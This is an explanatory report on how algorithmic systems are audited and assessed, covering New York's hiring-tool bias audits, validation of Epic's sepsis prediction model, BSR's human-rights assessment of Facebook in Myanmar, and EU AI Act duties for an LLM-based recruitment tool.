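An auditor may use test data when real records are too few for a statistically significant audit. The department has not defined how many records are enough, and it sets no standard for test data. About 16 per cent of reports relied on test data. In at least one case the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such figures do not show how the tool treats people. While the city was still drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society's *Response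 to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their tools treat actual job seekers.

Some auditors also issued verdicts the law doesn't require. One declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

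### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was ineffective. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt on DCI Consulting's blog, describes the audit in detail. DCI sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it gains if enforcement tightens, but the post's main figures match DLA Piper's.

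The Comptroller's staff first tested the complaints system, because the department mostly waits for complaints before it acts. They called the city's 311 information line posing as members of the public, and 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

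The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted results. The figure counts possible violations, not companies. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the check left out employers that had published nothing. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

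The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to investigate why there are so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

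Researchers disagree about whether the department could do more under the present law. Wright and colleagues write that it has no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports Timko and Schmidt at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers bring proceedings without a complaint. Even so, a lawyer with no power to inspect an employer's hiring process would struggle to prove that a score outweighed every other criterion.

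### The case for a narrow rule

Despite these faults, the rule's narrowness has advantages. The auditor needs only applicants' groups and outcomes, not the vendor's code or the model's weights. The calculation is the same for a simple statistical formula and a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model. Outsiders can also check the published figures. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the applicant numbers in the same table. Because the rule's duties were specific, the Comptroller's staff could list specific failings.

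The law may also have changed behaviour without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools. Wright and colleagues consider this kind of internal rethinking the law's most likely benefit. Dropping the tools may not reduce discrimination, though. Employers don't have to publish selection rates for human recruiters, and in Amsterdam the caseworkers were also biased.

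Each audit examines only one step of hiring and two characteristics. It does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, or what recruiters do with the shortlist. In Illinois, by contrast, human rights law has since January 2026 prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Such a prohibition applies directly to outcomes, but it does not establish how anyone would detect a breach.

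Wright and colleagues propose setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. That would let auditors decide whether a tool passes, but as long as employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, it would also give those with poor results another reason to conclude that it doesn't. The city should therefore first adopt their other proposal, which is to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register a compliant audit with the city before using a tool. Neither extending coverage nor requiring registration would make the audit's calculation harder to check.

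### Federal changes that affect the law

Local Law 144 draws on federal rules that the EEOC is now withdrawing. On 16 October 2026 the agency sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Employers could still face disparate-impact claims, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act. New York's calculation would also stay in place, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule.

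The city's law defines the categories an audit must cover as the race and sex categories that employers must report to the federal government on the EEO-1 form. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), on 9 November the EEOC sent for review a final rule that would abolish the form. If the form is abolished, the law, read literally, could require an audit across categories that no longer exist, although a court might hold that it still refers to the old ones.

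A separate federal proposal would end employers' duty to keep data for analysing hiring decisions by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers then collected less of this data, the race, sex or ethnicity of more applicants would be unknown, and more auditors would have grounds to use test data.

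## A sepsis alert that hospitals bought from a software company

Amsterdam could inspect and change every part of Smart Check because its own staff had built it. Hospitals often buy predictive models from software companies, so the split between a model's maker and its users is older than general-purpose AI. One of these, the Epic Sepsis Model, is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

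Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors and nurses often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals, and the sepsis model comes with it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates the first version to 2018. That version is a logistic regression, a statistical method much older than large language models. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it adds up weighted inputs, such as laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.

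Epic was both the developer and the application builder. It chose the training data, which came from three health organisations that it has not named, and decided what counted as a case of sepsis. Each hospital was a deployer. It held the records of its patients' outcomes, chose the score that triggered an alert and could switch the alerts off, but it could not retrain the model.

### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

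Researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used past records from the university's hospital system, Michigan Medicine, whose data had not been used to train the model. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6 per cent.

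The researchers first measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, while Epic's documents and earlier studies reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

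The researchers then examined the alerts at a score of 6, Michigan Medicine's threshold. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert, was 33 per cent. Specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that triggered none, was 83 per cent. The model raised alerts on 18 per cent of stays, and 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every score above 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to assess 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

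In ISO/IEC's terms this was a second-party check, because the researchers worked for one of Epic's customers. It was an evaluation rather than an audit, because nobody had set in advance how accurate a sepsis alert must be. The researchers could compare their results only with Epic's own figures.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The right threshold depends on who receives the alert, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. It missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. Changing the threshold also has no effect on the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

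The company also said that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients. But the weights in the first version were fixed, so a hospital's tuning probably mainly meant choosing a threshold, which could not have raised the AUC.

The researchers objected that the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7 per cent of cases. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These appear to be the same patients, since 183 is 7 per cent of the 2,552 cases. Whether finding them justified alerts on nearly one stay in five depends on how much staff time a hospital can spare.

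Epic rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about its training and accuracy. The researchers had complained that documents on the performance of such models were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Both claims can be true, because documents that customers can read may still be unavailable to everyone else.

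Epic's best argument concerned the definition of sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

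Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the alerts to lower sepsis mortality. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias because it compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alerts and identified cases from billing codes. If staff became more watchful and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

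### The revised model

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ damage as well as a suspected infection. Hospitals can now train the model on data from their own past patients.

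Wong, who also led the 2021 study, and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold at which each would catch 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Flagged visits that were correct |
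|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old model ran in the background on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, between 74 and 87 per cent of the visits the new version flagged were false alarms. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could also miss many more cases than Emory did, because at Michigan the model needed a threshold of 14 to reach the same sensitivity.

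The test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, that removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

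### Why one model scores differently in two hospitals

As with Amsterdam's welfare flags, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the problem is. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, then:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose three hospitals each admit 10,000 patients and use a model with 33 per cent sensitivity and 83 per cent specificity, as measured at Michigan in 2021.

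| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 700 (7%) | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 660 | 1,360 | 33% |

At Michigan's actual sepsis rate of 6.6 per cent, 12 per cent of the patients the model flags have sepsis, which matches the published figure. Staff at the hospital with the least sepsis would check 26 flagged patients for each real case, and staff at the one with the most would check three, although the model is equally good at telling patients with sepsis from those without at both hospitals.

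Sensitivity and specificity change with the patients too. In a study of nine hospitals, the original model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that very sick patients look much like patients with sepsis. These changes can outweigh the effect of the sepsis rate described above. In the 2026 study, MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its flags were correct because the model raised far fewer false alarms there.

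Results also depend on which predictions the researchers count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. The model used clinicians' orders as inputs, so a high score could simply reflect what they already suspected.

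The same problem appeared in two Houston emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 7,183 visits there with an alert. The patient had sepsis at some point in 31 per cent of these visits but developed it within six hours after the alert in only 8 per cent, and a vendor could report either figure as the model's accuracy.

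The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored one locally trained copy of the new model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The definition behind US hospital quality reporting produced 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. Sepsis-3 produced 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, and the federal public health agency's definition produced 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. Two hospitals with identical patients and software could therefore report different results if they defined sepsis differently.

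Staff affect both the alerts and the records that researchers use to check them. In Houston, an alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, soon after its first COVID-19 admissions, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

An alert may also lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Researchers using Sepsis-3 treat those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can help create the sepsis case that appears to confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. A useful alert can also look like a false alarm if prompt treatment prevents organ damage.

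### Testing the model locally

For these reasons, Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham did so before deciding whether to use the alerts. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs, and the hospital group trained the model on about 250,000 of its visits from early 2023. It then ran the model for more than five months in 2024 without showing anyone the scores, so they could not influence treatment. The hospitals Wong and colleagues studied could not hide the scores in this way because they already relied on sepsis alerts.

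Local training makes local testing more important, because each hospital group that trains the new version ends up with a different model under the same name. Epic's results from three sites cannot show how well another hospital's model works.

To run such a test, a hospital needs its patients' scores and outcomes and people who can analyze them. It does not need access to the model's inner workings. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged hospitals to employ data scientists to do this analysis, but Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them.

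### A federal disclosure rule and its repeal

In late 2023 the US health department's technology office, ONC, adopted a rule to make companies that sell certified health record software tell users more. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments, so vendors have a strong reason to comply.

The rule covered tools that make predictions or recommendations based on relationships learned from training data. A vendor that supplied such a tool as part of its certified software had to disclose 31 facts about it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, its funding source, its training and test data, and whether it used patients' demographic details. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to provide this information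 in plain language within the software. They also had to manage the tool's risks. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to document them.

The facts could help a hospital decide what to check. A buyer who learned that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, for example, would have had a reason to doubt the advertised accuracy. But disclosure could not replace a local test. Epic's customers could already see the formula and the company's accuracy figures before the rule existed, and those figures did not hold at Michigan.

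ONC proposed to abolish the disclosure duty in December 2025, a year after vendors had to comply. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A year was little time to demonstrate any benefit. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the duty, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

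The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, kept this cut but dropped many of the others ONC had proposed. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the disclosure requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027, so the disclosure duty is still in force in early December.

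Vendors may still have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). A hospital that wants the same facts about a new tool may have to negotiate for them before buying it.

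## The human-rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human-rights impact assessment of its effect on Myanmar from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit consultancy whose members include many large companies. Researchers could check Epic's alerts against hospital records of sepsis, but Facebook's effect had no such measure, because the possible harms ranged from killings to the mistaken deletion of harmless posts.

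Fewer than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet in 2009, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). By 2018 about 20 million people there used Facebook, roughly the whole online population, although the company had no staff or offices in the country. In August 2018 a UN fact-finding mission reported evidence of serious crimes under international law and described how people had used Facebook to spread hostility towards the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority.

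### The UN Guiding Principles and the severity test

BSR based its method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not a treaty and have no enforcement body. They call on a company to adopt a public policy on human rights and then to repeat four steps:

1. Identify the harms the company is involved in, or could be, and consult the people affected.
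2. Act on the findings.
3. Track whether the action works.
4. Report publicly on the results.

An impact assessment covers the first step and proposes actions for the second.

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity has three parts. Scope is the number of people affected, scale is how serious the harm is for each of them, and remediability is how fully a remedy could restore them to their earlier position. An irreversible harm to a few people can therefore be more severe than a harm to millions.

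The company's duties depend on its connection to the harm. If it caused the harm, it should stop and provide a remedy. If it contributed, it should end its contribution, help provide a remedy and press the others involved to change. If it is only linked to the harm through its products or business relationships, it should use what influence it has but does not owe a remedy.

### BSR's interviews and findings

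BSR carried out the assessment from May to September 2018. Its staff read Facebook's documents, interviewed employees and visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings that Facebook managed and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, local organisations, technology start-ups and government representatives. BSR kept their names confidential for their safety. It counted affected people together with other interested parties, so readers cannot tell how many of the 60 had been targets of abuse.

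BSR started from the full range of rights in the main international agreements and prioritized seven: security, privacy, freedom of expression and association, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. It treated the last two as opportunities, such as helping people trade online. The table compares its ratings for two of the risks.

| | Hate speech and incitement stay online | Facebook removes legitimate posts by mistake |
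|---|---|---|
| Scope | A large minority of users, especially women, minorities and activists | Potentially all 20 million users |
| Scale | Severe, with lives at risk | Less severe, though serious in some cases, such as during elections |
| Remediability | Facebook can delete a post but cannot undo an injury | Facebook can often restore the post |
| Likelihood over five years | High, and already happening | High, for occasional errors |
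| Facebook's connection | Linked, through its users' actions | Contributed |
| Facebook's influence | Considerable, but limited by the political causes of the conflict | Direct control over its own errors |

BSR published no scores for these ratings, so another assessor could rank the risks differently on the same facts. The interviews provided information that testing Facebook's software could not. Most of the people BSR consulted worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much content. One explained that people in Myanmar were much closer to the harm than the foreigners who worried about free speech. Activists also told BSR that harassment on Facebook was itself silencing people.

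BSR's most consequential judgement was that Facebook was linked to the incitement but had not contributed to it, which meant that Facebook owed the victims no remedy under the principles. BSR made this judgement on incomplete evidence. It noted that an algorithm ranks the posts each user sees, but recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread in Myanmar. If the ranking had helped hateful posts to spread, Facebook would arguably have contributed. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) counts enabling or incentivising others to cause harm as contributing.

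### Recommendations and Facebook's response

BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a company-wide human rights policy and carry out similar assessments in other high-risk countries. For Myanmar, it called for more reviewers who knew the country, stricter action on misinformation that could lead to violence, and public data on enforcement. It also advised Facebook to explore preserving deleted posts as evidence and to plan for the 2020 elections.

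Facebook published the assessment in November 2018 with a reply from one of its product policy managers. In the reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) reported that Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, up from the 60 it had reported in August. The company had begun to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence and was preserving data for investigators. In August 2020 it announced that it had started giving this data to a UN body collecting evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

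Facebook promised less on the human rights policy. BSR had asked for a public commitment covering the whole company, but Warofka described the recommendation as a policy on content moderation and wrote that Facebook was looking into it.

Facebook also said that it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar for hate speech in the third quarter of 2018, and that it found 63 per cent of them before anyone reported them, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017. The increase shows that Facebook relied less on users' reports, but the figures do not measure how much hate speech it missed, because they exclude posts that nobody found or reported.

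The assessment's own effect is hard to isolate. Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of Myanmar's armed forces, in August 2018, while BSR was still working on the assessment. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later said on its page *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* that the recommendations informed significant investments in content moderation and in how it manages human rights, but Facebook had begun some of this work before BSR finished.

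### Late, paid for by Facebook and hard to enforce

Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, six years before the assessment. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should look for risks before it starts a new activity and keep looking afterwards. BSR responded in part by focusing on risks over the next five years, especially around the 2020 elections. This could help limit later harm but could not make up for the lack of an earlier assessment.

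Facebook also paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. The commission gave BSR access to employees whom an uninvited researcher might never have met. But BSR depended on what Facebook told it, and Facebook commented on the recommendations before BSR completed the report. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the report "anodyne" and disputed news coverage that treated it as Facebook admitting fault.

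The two documents partly support that criticism. Warofka wrote that BSR had concluded Facebook was not doing enough before 2018 to prevent people from using it to incite violence. BSR's executive summary contains no such sentence. Elsewhere in the report, BSR writes that Facebook and the people BSR consulted thought earlier efforts had fallen short.

Nobody could make Facebook carry out BSR's recommendations. BSR stated that its work was "not an audit", and it did not judge how well Facebook's policies worked in practice. A stricter examination against fixed criteria might not have served Myanmar better. Facebook had passed its latest assessment by the Global Network Initiative, whose members promise to protect privacy and free expression against government demands. The criteria for that assessment did not cover users who incited violence against other users. BSR could examine that problem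 because it had not limited itself to a list of requirements.

### Three procedures for assessing AI systems

Public bodies have since turned this kind of assessment into procedures for algorithms and AI. In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University wrote one for the Dutch interior ministry. It is a set of questions for a public body to discuss before it develops or uses an algorithm, covering the purpose, the data and how staff will use the results. The public body then decides whether the algorithm would infringe a fundamental right and, if so, whether the aim justifies the infringement and whether a less intrusive method would work.

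The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into an analysis of the system and its setting, consultation, a detailed risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. Assessors judge severity with the same three-part test as BSR and also consider the probability of harm. They can stop after the first stage if the risks are low.

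Article 27 of the EU AI Act is binding and will apply from 2 December 2027 under amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026). For most systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their purpose, it covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It also covers any firm that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would not normally cover a private employer that uses an AI hiring tool.

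According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a page on a compliance website, the deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system. It must also describe the groups affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

| Procedure | Who completes it | When | Outside check |
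|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch assessment | A team at the public body, with legal, technical and policy staff | Before the body develops or uses the algorithm | None required |
| HUDERIA | The public authority or company's project team | From the planning stage, with later reviews | None required, and consulting affected people is optional |
| Article 27 | The deployer | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | The deployer sends the completed form to a regulator but does not need its approval |

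None of the three requires an outsider to examine the system or the answers. Article 27 comes closest, because a regulator receives the form. But it does not require the deployer to consult the affected groups, and its list of contents does not include whether the deployer should use AI for the task at all, a question that the Dutch assessment and HUDERIA both include. Amsterdam's experience shows the limits of letting the project's owner answer that question. The city carried out a human-rights assessment and still went ahead against its Participation Council's advice.

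HUDERIA also treats benefits differently from the Guiding Principles. BSR explains that, under the principles, a company cannot use a product's benefits to excuse a failure to respect rights. HUDERIA's assessors consider early on whether the system is compatible with human rights and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so a welfare office could count the money it expects to save as a reason to use a model.

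The EU's AI Office must produce a standard questionnaire for Article 27. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had earlier set out elements for a model template. The questionnaire's design matters because a deployer could complete it without speaking to anyone the system affects.

### Assessing a general-purpose model

Facebook was also a general service, with more than two billion users, but BSR could choose one country and interview people there. A model's developer often has no such fixed setting to study, which changes the method. BSR's 2025 assessment covers the whole chain of companies behind generative AI, from data suppliers through developers and application builders to deployers.

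The list of rights still works for a general-purpose model, since a developer can ask how the model might affect privacy or equality before anyone builds a product on it. The severity test becomes much weaker, because scope no longer helps to rank the risks when nearly all of them could affect a very large number of people, and scale and remediability depend on the use. In BSR's example, the sentence "I will kill you" would be harmful from a children's learning app but unremarkable in a novel-writing tool. BSR also found estimates of likelihood less informative for the whole chain than for a specific product.

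Consultation also differed in the 2025 assessment, when BSR spoke to people from the industry, academics and civil society organisations. The Guiding Principles allow a company to consult such experts when it cannot reach the people affected. But an expert on digital rights may not know which wrong answer would harm an electricity customer most.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so any dangerous ability that others could draw out of the model will remain available. The developer can judge this aspect of severity without knowing how the model will be used. Because the principles give priority to harms that delay would make irreversible, the developer should assess this risk before release.

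A developer can also carry out a full assessment when it deploys the model itself. BSR points out that OpenAI both trains models and runs ChatGPT. OpenAI could choose a country, study how people there use ChatGPT and interview those at risk, much as BSR did in Myanmar. This would not cover products that other companies build on the same model, but it would provide evidence from actual use.

For those other products, the deployer has to identify the affected people, consult them, judge how serious an error would be and handle complaints. The electricity supplier with a chatbot could do much of this. It knows which customers are in debt and what happens to them after a missed payment, and it can test the finished chatbot with realistic questions. But it cannot predict how the chatbot will behave after the developer changes the model.

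BSR found that deployers are best placed to notice problems in use but may lack the money, skills or information to deal with them. Developers have no commercial need to stay in contact with companies further along the chain after a sale, and often cannot monitor how people use their models. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* therefore gives separate guidance to each party in the chain.

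Article 27 also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an assessment by the system's provider. That could help with technical facts that the deployer cannot establish, but not with identifying the groups affected "in the specific context", which Article 27 also requires, because a provider writing for many customers cannot know them all.

Remedy is difficult because several companies can contribute to the same harm. BSR imagines a music tool that writes lyrics inciting violence against women. The data supplier had not cleaned its data, the developer had tested mainly for Western contexts, the application builder had outdated filters, the deployer had not tested the tool for its own setting, and a user had deliberately evaded the safeguards. If every company claimed that it was merely linked to the harm, the victim would have no one to turn to. BSR proposes a single point of contact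 to coordinate the remedy, so that companies cannot blame one another.

BSR wrote in February 2025 that few companies had published human-rights assessments of AI in full, and its own earlier assessments of generative AI products were not public. It cited Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI business as a published example, but that assessment covers a whole line of business rather than one model. BSR recommends that developers use their assessments to write guidance for application builders, and consider making compliance a condition of the contract.

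## A recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose model

BSR advised developers to write guidance for the companies that build on their models. EU law already requires developers to supply some documentation, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines whether that documentation is enough for a company that builds a tool to screen job applicants. Clara Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to design such a tool, which would use another company's language model without training it further. They then wrote 488 questions to help the builder show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements.

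The tool exists only as a design, so the researchers could not measure how well it ranks applicants or whether it discriminates. They have not yet tested the questions with companies that run such tools. The paper describes in detail the evidence expected under the law and which company holds it.

### From CV to hiring decision

The first stage is parsing, in which software extracts job titles, dates and qualifications from the job description and from each CV, which can have almost any layout. If the software misses a year of part-time work, the later stages won't have it either.

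The second stage is representation. The tool turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In the third stage, the tool scores each applicant by comparing the CV's vector with the job's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Suppose the job's vector is (3, 4), one applicant's is (4, 3) and another's is (4, 0). The first applicant scores 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the second scores 12 ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and usually no single entry stands for a skill such as bookkeeping, so nobody can tell from the score what counted against a rejected applicant.

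The tool then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision but may never look at anyone below the cutoff. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask whether the tool reminds recruiters that it has left people out, how it treats scores too close to separate, and whether it keeps a record of applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist.

A builder can also have the language model read a CV and rate the applicant in a single step. This takes less work, but it leaves no parsed record to compare with the CV. A builder that keeps the stages separate can at least find the stage where an error began, even if the same model performs them all.

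### Who owes what under the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use of AI. That classification is based on the software's purpose, whereas New York's audit requirement depends on how much weight recruiters give the software's score.

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of the language model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give application builders a shorter version, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

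The application builder, here the bank, is responsible for the finished tool. Articles 9 to 15 require it to manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the tool, keep logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure the tool is suitably accurate and secure. After release, it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents.

The deployer is the bank's human resources department, so the builder and the deployer belong to the same organisation, as they did in Amsterdam. The model comes from outside it. The department's staff must oversee the tool, suspend it if a risk appears and tell applicants that AI contributed to the decision. Under Article 86, applicants can ask for an explanation of the main elements of that decision.

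The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office also supervises applications that a model's developer or its sister companies build on that model. National authorities supervise most other applications, including a bank's hiring tool built on another company's model.

### A check the builder makes on itself

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it is sold or used. For some systems, an outside certifier called a notified body does this. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies evaluate employment systems, but this conflicts with a 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the amendment, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that involve notified bodies.

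Under the EU AI Act, the builder of a hiring tool assesses its own work, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party check. A national authority can examine the documents later, but no outsider has to examine the tool before recruiters start using it. New York's law, by contrast, requires an outside auditor but sets no standard for the tool's results.

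The builder also sets many of the standards its tool must meet. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 allows any remaining risk that the builder judges acceptable. Punzi and colleagues can only ask which thresholds the builder chose and why. The European standards that should eventually make these terms more precise are late.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

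| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
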